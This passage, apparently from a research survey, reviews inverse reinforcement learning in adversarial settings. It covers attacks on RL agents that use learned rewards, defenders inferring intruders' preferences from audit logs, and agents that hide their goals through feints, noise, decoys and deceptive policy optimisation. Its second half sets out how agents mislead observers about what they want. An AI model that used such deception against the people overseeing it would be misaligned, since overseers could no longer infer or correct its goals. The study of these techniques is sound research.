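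In the thesis, however, the attacker already knows the victim's reward, and the unknown is the value. This matters in a game because a value depends on the expected opponent, so a team's value estimated from ordinary matches may be wrong when the team faces an attacker. Casper calls the findings preliminary, and with only two runs per condition, a modest improvement would be hard to tell from luck.

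### Rewards for what the attacker wants

Some attackers don't care about the victim's reward. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins. Minimising the robot's reward would keep it away from the coins, but the attacker may want it to run into a bomb. The paper's method therefore learns a reward for the behaviour the attacker wants, using comparisons between pairs of short trajectories. This reward describes the attacker's goal, not the victim's, so learning it isn't IRL applied to the victim.

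The experiments compare a learned reward with the true one inside the same attack. In eight tasks, the attacker tried to make a simulated robot arm handle an object at a place far from its intended target. With an earlier attack method, the success rate averaged 63 per cent when the attacker had the true reward and 13 per cent when it had a learned one. The true reward did better in all eight tasks. The reward was learned from 9,000 comparisons per task, which a simulated judge answered without mistakes, so labelling errors can't explain the difference.

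Yet Bai and colleagues' new method, which also relies on a learned reward, averaged 85 per cent success. It trains a separate policy to demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants, whereas the earlier method learns only from what the victim does under attack. Bai and colleagues suggest that the earlier method cannot explore enough because the victim is fixed. If so, its comparisons rarely included anything close to the wanted behaviour, and so gave little information for learning the reward. A third method averaged below 1 per cent success with either reward.

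According to the main text, the true reward was the one for the attacker's chosen task, but according to an appendix it was the victim's own. The first seems more likely. With the true reward, the earlier method got the object within five centimetres of the chosen spot in 99 per cent of attempts at one task and 100 per cent at another. An attack that only spoiled the victim's task would be unlikely to do that.

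*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) instead uses demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from what the victim does under attack, and its output takes the place of a reward, much as in adversarial IRL. The attacks were meant to make robot arms do the opposite of what the arms had learned, such as opening a window instead of closing it. Reversing the sign of the victim's reward isn't enough, because an arm can fail to close a window in many ways without opening it.

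The following scores are averages over their ten tasks, measured by the reward for the attacker's chosen task:

| What the attacker has | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random tampering) | 972 |
| True reward for the chosen task | 2,963 |
| 20 demonstrations of the chosen task | 3,147 |
| Direct control, with a policy trained for the chosen task | 4,545 |

The second and third rows both come from attackers that couldn't look inside the victim's network. On average, lacking the true reward did not make their attacks less effective. In some tasks, what the attacker had access to made little difference. When the attacker's chosen task was to open a window, none of the attacks scored above 566, although a policy trained for the task scored 4,508. The victim's normal behaviour was probably too different from the chosen task for slight tampering to turn it into the opposite.

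These attacks also expose a weakness in defences built around the victim's reward. When the attacker wanted the victim to close a window, the best attack scored 4,505 with no defence and 4,270 after the victim had trained against attacks on its own reward. Training the victim to react less to small changes in what it senses, which doesn't require guessing what the attacker wants, cut the score to about 480.

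### When an inferred reward would be good enough

None of these studies plans one attack with a reward inferred from the victim's behaviour and another with the true reward, then compares the damage. Casper infers something from the victim's behaviour but already has the reward. Bai and colleagues and Yamabe and colleagues compare a learned signal with a true reward, but both represent the attacker's goal. There is therefore very little evidence on the central question, and most of what follows comes from the theory.

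Attacks that tamper with what the victim senses are the easiest to analyse, because they change the victim's policy but not the environment's dynamics. The attacker has to rank the policies it could bring about and pick the worst for the victim. Potential shaping doesn't affect this ranking, so it doesn't make the attacker's plan any worse.

Skalse and colleagues proved a regret bound for their STARC distance that applies to any two policies. It therefore also limits how much less damage an attacker does by choosing the worst policy under the inferred reward instead of the worst policy under the true reward.

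A small distance is hard to achieve, though, because the attacker needs an inferred reward that is accurate for bad outcomes. Suppose the victim is the agent that walks from cell 2 to cell 4, and the attacker can make it end up somewhere else.

| Where the victim ends up | Value lost under P | Value lost under Q |
|---|---|---|
| It walks to cell 3 and stays there | 8.1 | 2.025 |
| It stays in cell 2 | 8.1 | 4.275 |
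| It walks to cell 0 and stays there | 8.1 | 8.55 |

An attacker that infers P has no reason to prefer one of these outcomes to another. If the true reward is Q and the attacker happens to choose the first outcome, it does only 24 per cent of the damage it could have done. The opposite error doesn't reduce the damage, because an attacker that infers Q chooses cell 0, and the victim still loses all 8.1 if the true reward is P. The success signal in Zheng and colleagues' experiments would have the same weakness as P in this example if success meant reaching cell 4, because the signal is the same for every failure.

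The victim's behaviour gives the least evidence about these outcomes, because a competent victim avoids them. If it pursues P by softmax choice with $\beta = 5$, it steps left from cell 2 about once in 2,200 choices, and left again from cell 1 about once in 1,000. It therefore goes straight from cell 2 to cell 0 about once in 2.3 million walks. This lack of data is often tolerable for a helper, because its plans mostly lead through states the agent likes. But an attacker looking for the worst outcome has to rely on the part of the reward with the least evidence.

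The third difficulty is that some attacks change the dynamics. Someone who blocks a road or moves an obstacle changes where the victim's actions lead. So does an opponent in a game, since the result of the victim's move depends on what the opponent does. In these cases, the attacker needs the inferred reward to transfer to the changed dynamics.

If the attacker blocks the way into cell 4, the victim can get no further than cell 3. Starting from cell 2, the victim loses all 8.1 under P but only 2.025 under Q. An attacker that has watched only the original walk can't tell which of these losses the block would cause.

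The figures 8.1 and 2.025 also depend on the units. Multiplying Q by four would raise the second figure to 8.1. An attacker that has to weigh the damage against its own costs would need to know this scale. Whatever the units, though, the loss is 100 per cent of the most the victim could lose in the original row under P, and 24 per cent under Q. These percentages are enough for an attacker that only wants to choose between ways to interfere.

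Shaping did no harm while the dynamics stayed fixed, but it can mislead the attacker now that they have changed. Reward F is the shaped version of P that gives zero for correct steps and penalises mistakes. Stored as a table, F still gives zero for each attempt to step right from cell 3, even though the victim now stays where it is. The attacker would conclude that closing the way does the victim no harm. Written as a formula, F gives a penalty of 0.9 for each failed attempt. Discounted from cell 2, these penalties add up to 8.1, which is the true loss. The logarithm of the victim's policy has the same fault as the table.

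## Studies of defenders inferring goals and agents concealing them

Like attackers, defenders see what an opponent does and want to know what it is after. After a break-in, their only evidence is often a log. Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover an intruder's preferences from such logs. They argue that attackers change their tools constantly but their preferences much less, so a profile of preferences could help identify the intruder.

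### Attackers' preferences from audit logs

The data come from exercises organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which testers played the part of skilled intruders. Shinde and Doshi used the logs of six attacks, four on a FreeBSD computer and two on a Linux one. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn the log into a graph that shows which programs, files and network connections affected which others.
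2. Match parts of the graph to templates for eight actions, such as getting in, downloading a tool or deleting evidence.
3. Treat the sequence of actions as a trajectory in a small Markov decision process. The state records whether the attacker is inside, with what privileges, whether it has contacted its own server and whether it has left evidence.
4. Infer weights for six features of the reward, once with a Bayesian method that returns the most probable reward and once with a maximum-likelihood method.

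| Feature | Main action that counts towards it |
|---|---|
| Discoverability | Downloading tools to the computer |
| Attributability | Contacting the attacker's own server |
| Sophistication | Breaking in with full privileges from the start |
| Impact | Gaining higher privileges once inside |
| Duration | Copying data out |
| Evasion | Deleting evidence |

The six attacks contained between 7 and 55 actions each. The Bayesian method put attributability and discoverability in the top group of preferences for every attack. The group also included evasion in the three attacks where the attacker deleted evidence, and sophistication only in the one attack that began with full privileges. A feature reached the top group exactly when the attacker had taken the matching action, so a checklist of actions would have produced the same top groups.

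Nobody knew the attackers' real preferences, so Shinde and Doshi checked the results in three other ways. The two methods ranked the features similarly, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.94. Policies trained on the inferred rewards also achieved values fairly close to the attackers' own, but both values were measured with the inferred reward, so this only tests whether the reward reproduces the behaviour. Finally, the inferred preferences broadly matched a list of expected features for each attack, but that list came from the storyline of the same attack, so the match isn't independent evidence.

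The six intruders probably contacted their servers and downloaded tools because the attack required it, although the results, taken literally, mean that all six liked being traceable. If so, the method has treated means as ends, the error that Marklund and colleagues describe. It can also treat inability as dislike. The Bayesian method gave impact a negative weight for one intruder who never gained higher privileges, but an intruder who tried to gain them and failed without leaving a trace would have produced the same record.

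A profile could still help identify a culprit without revealing any true motives, as long as it stayed the same across one attacker's break-ins and differed between attackers. Shinde and Doshi didn't test this. Two of their six attacks produced identical groupings of the features, and another two differed only in where sophistication came among the low-ranked features.

### Recognising a known strategy

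An observer has an easier task if it only has to recognise which of a few known strategies an opponent is using. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, simulated 36 matches between two teams of computer-controlled soldiers. In each match they told one team to assault, flank or fall back, so they knew its true strategy. They inferred that team's reward from six features of a soldier's position relative to both teams, using a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

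For each match, a classifier was trained on the other 35 and then used the inferred reward to identify the strategy. It was correct 72 per cent of the time (26 matches), compared with 61 per cent (22 matches) for a classifier that used a direct summary of the behaviour. Always guessing the most common strategy would have been correct 36 per cent of the time. Both classifiers therefore learned something, but the difference of four matches between them could be luck.

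Many of the failures occurred because the teams started very close to each other and soldiers often died before they could carry out a plan. When Rucker and colleagues grouped the rewards by similarity, seven matches with different strategies ended up together, and all seven had this problem.

### A game in which only one side knows the goal

Both of these studies take the opponent's behaviour at face value, but an opponent who knows that somebody is trying to infer its goal may act differently. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2019) models this situation as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. A parameter $\theta$ describes what the attacker wants. Both sides know how likely each value of $\theta$ is, but only the attacker knows the actual value. At each step, both sides act simultaneously and then see each other's action.

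If the defender knew the attacker's strategy $\pi_A$, it could update its belief $b$ after seeing action $a$ in state $s$:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi_A(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_A(a \mid s, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

This is the same rule as in Bayesian IRL, where the observer assumes a fixed behavioural model such as softmax choice. Here, however, the attacker chooses $\pi_A$ to do well against a defender who is trying to learn from it. The defender doesn't know $\pi_A$, so it can't calculate this belief. Zhang and colleagues instead solve a related "dual" game, which gives the defender a good response to each observed action without needing $\pi_A$.

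They illustrate the idea with a thief who can go to a museum or a gallery in each of two rounds, and a guard who can protect one of them. This thief values the museum's items at 2/3 and the gallery's at 1/3. The thief gets the full value if the guard is elsewhere and half of it on average if the guard is there.

Suppose the guard learned from an old record that the thief prefers the gallery, but the thief now prefers the museum. The guard protects the gallery in both rounds, and the thief gets 2/3 from the museum each time, a total of 4/3. A guard without a record chooses at random in the first round, sees the thief go to the museum, and protects the museum in the second. Against this guard, the thief expects 1/2 from the first round and 1/3 from the second, a total of 5/6.

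This calculation assumes that the thief doesn't try to mislead the guard, although the thief would gain more by doing so. If the thief goes to the gallery first, they expect only 1/4 from that round, but the guard then protects the gallery and the thief takes 2/3 from the museum. The total is 11/12, more than 5/6.

A guard that expects this feint can do better. If the thief is equally likely to have these preferences or the reverse, the guard should choose at random in the first round, then protect the place the thief has just visited with probability 7/8. The thief's expected total is then 7/8 whether or not it feints. Compared with trusting the evidence completely, this strategy does slightly worse against a thief that doesn't feint and slightly better against one that does.

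The old record is useless in this example only because the thief's taste has changed. If the record had been right, the guard would have protected the museum twice and limited the thief to 2/3, the guard's best result.

The main experiment has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues generated random networks with 6 to 10 nodes, where each node is something the attacker can achieve and each link is a way to get from one to another. An attempt succeeds 80 per cent of the time unless the defender blocks it at that step. The attacker has one of ten sets of preferences. On average, the attacker earned less against a defender who inferred its goal during the attack than against one who relied on a goal inferred from earlier attacks. But the goal inferred from earlier attacks was generally not the attacker's current one.

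Zhang and colleagues say the defender has the advantage because the attacker "can only deceive for so long" before it must pursue what it wants. Their defender also benefits considerably from seeing every action and knowing the full list of possible goals.

### Policies trained to be private

An agent's owner might try to protect the reward during training, before anyone observes the agent. The standard tool is differential privacy, which adds noise to a calculation so that its result reveals little about any small part of the input. When the input is a reward function, the guarantee is that for any set $G$ of policies,

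$$\Pr[\pi \in G \mid R] \leq e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[\pi \in G \mid R'] + \delta$$

whenever the Euclidean distance between the rewards $R$ and $R'$ is at most 1. Here $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure, and $\epsilon$ is called the privacy budget. A smaller budget means more noise and more privacy.

Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested whether this protects the reward in practice. They trained agents in 24 grid worlds, using eight combinations of learning algorithm and noise and nine privacy budgets from 0.1 to infinity (no privacy). The observer knew the grid and the whole trained policy, and inferred the reward with a linear programme like Ng and Russell's. Prakash and colleagues then measured how far the inferred reward was from the true one.

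The distance didn't depend on the privacy budget. The learning algorithm seemed to matter more. Rewards were easiest to reconstruct from value iteration, an exact planning method, and hardest from deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, although the policies performed about equally well.

This may be because the guarantee only covers rewards that are close together. In the five cells, reward P is at a distance of 1 from a reward that is zero everywhere. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring $\delta$, no policy can be more than 1.11 times as likely under one of these rewards as under the other. Multiplying P by 100 doesn't change the best policy, but it makes the distance from the zero reward 100 times as large. The permitted ratio is then $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the policy can show clearly that the agent wants to reach cell 4.

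The result could also mean that the reconstruction was equally poor at every budget. The linear programme returns only one of the many rewards that fit a policy, and a number-by-number distance counts even harmless differences as errors. In one grid the reconstruction showed an obstacle clearly, while in another it marked a dead end as rewarding. The experiment is good evidence that adding noise didn't help, but much weaker evidence of how much an observer could learn.

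### The cost of misleading behaviour

An agent can also choose its actions to mislead, instead of adding noise. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the observer knows several possible rewards but not which one is real. One deceptive agent considers only actions that make progress towards its real goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. Another mixes honest and irrational behaviour.

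Liu and colleagues tested these agents on an automated system for recognising goals and on 69 people who had reason to expect deception. Both kinds of agent hid their rewards better than an honest one. The partly irrational agent was more deceptive but earned less of its real reward. The real reward became clearer when the observer saw more actions, as it did with honest agents.

The five-cell example shows why deception can lose an agent a lot of reward and work only briefly. Suppose an agent in cell 2 is pursuing reward P, but the observer thinks it is equally likely to be pursuing P or trying to reach cell 0. The observer assumes that the agent chooses actions by softmax with $\beta = 1$.

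| What the observer has seen | Probability that the agent wants cell 4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| A step left | 0.18 |
| A step left, then back to cell 2 | 0.52 |
| The same, then a step right | 0.84 |

The detour delays the agent by two steps and reduces its value from 8.1 to 6.56, a loss of 19 per cent. It misleads the observer for only one step. If the alternative goal were cell 3, the agent could at first hide its intentions without losing any value, because a step right from cell 2 is the best move for either goal.

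*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) studies a similar trade-off for a radar whose enemy target tries to infer its budget, the limit on the signals the radar can send. The paper assumes that the target already knows the radar's reward and controls that reward by creating interference.

The target infers the radar's budget by changing the interference and recording how the radar responds. If a different signal would have worked better, the radar presumably didn't choose it because it exceeded that budget. Many such comparisons narrow down the possible budgets, and the target trusts a candidate budget more if it satisfies the comparisons by a wide margin.

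The radar can therefore hide its budget by choosing signals as if the budget were slightly different, which makes the true budget fit the evidence less well. Pattanayak and colleagues calculate the smallest departure from the budget that reduces the margin by a chosen amount. In a simulation with 100 rounds of interference, more concealment required a larger departure. With complete concealment, the true budget fails the target's test, so a target that relies on the test will wrongly reject that budget.

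### Deception with decoys

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much reward an agent loses by deceiving an observer and how well the deception works. In diversionary deception, the agent tries to make the observer draw any wrong conclusion. In targeted deception, it tries to make the observer draw a particular wrong conclusion, and in equivocal deception, it makes a false goal look as likely as the real one.

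Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $x^*$ be these numbers for the best honest policy. For diversionary deception, the agent maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} \left[R(s,a)\,x(s,a) + w\,\big(x(s,a) - x^*(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

The weight $w$ sets how strongly the agent tries to differ from the honest policy. The cost has a simple limit. The honest policy would score $\sum R\,x^*$ on this objective, so the deceptive policy $x_d$ must score at least as much. Rearranging gives

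$$\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\big(x^*(s,a) - x_d(s,a)\big) \leq w \sum_{s,a} \big(x_d(s,a) - x^*(s,a)\big)^2$$

The left side is the reward lost through deception. For targeted deception, the agent is instead penalised for differing from a chosen false pattern of behaviour, and for equivocal deception, it is penalised for spending different amounts of time at the real and false goals.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated computer network with one real agent and four decoys. The observer recorded 500 trajectories of 500 steps each, inferred rewards with IRL, and picked the agent that seemed most important. These are the results over 100 runs for an observer using maximum entropy IRL with a neural network:

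| Type of deception | Weight | Runs in which the observer picked the real agent | Share of the best possible reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99 or 100 | 100% |
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | 98.04% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | 99.95% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 | 99.99% |

With targeted deception, the observer picked the intended decoy every time. But more diversionary deception didn't always work better. At a weight of 0.9, the observer found the real agent in 42 runs, about twice as often as random guessing would. The objective rewards the agent for behaving differently from the honest policy, which doesn't necessarily mislead the observer.

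The loss of reward is also small because of the decoys. Kim and colleagues set the decoys' rewards at 1 per cent of the real agent's, so the system loses almost nothing when the decoys behave oddly. The agent in the five cells had no decoys and lost far more by taking a single misleading step.

### When the opponent chooses the observer's error

Deception is a form of misspecification in which an opponent chooses how its behaviour departs from the observer's model, in order to cause the error it wants. This makes some reassuring results less useful. Hong and colleagues' example of a badly misleading record of behaviour is very unlikely to arise by chance, but an agent that knows the observer's method can produce such a record on purpose.

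Good performance doesn't guarantee honesty either, as targeted deception in the network experiment showed. More data won't necessarily help, since the observer already had 250,000 recorded steps per run, and a consistent deception doesn't average out over a long record the way random mistakes tend to.

How long deception lasts seems to depend on whether the agent has to reveal its goal to collect its reward. The thief must eventually go to the museum, and an agent with reward P must go to cell 4. In the network, the decoys can keep up the false pattern indefinitely while the real agent earns its reward.

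An observer can respond by including deception in its model of the agent's behaviour. The guard does this by protecting the thief's last location only seven times in eight. But to calculate that probability, the guard had to know what the thief might want and how much the thief could gain from a feint. The observers in the radar and network studies don't expect deception, and both papers leave the study of observers who expect it to later work.

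Shinde and Doshi didn't test their method on intruders who were trying to mislead it. An intruder who knew the six features could easily change its profile by downloading a tool it didn't need or contacting an extra server. If defenders used these profiles to identify culprits, one group could try to imitate another. Sophistication would be harder to fake, because only an intruder who can break in with full privileges can demonstrate that ability, though it could also hide it.
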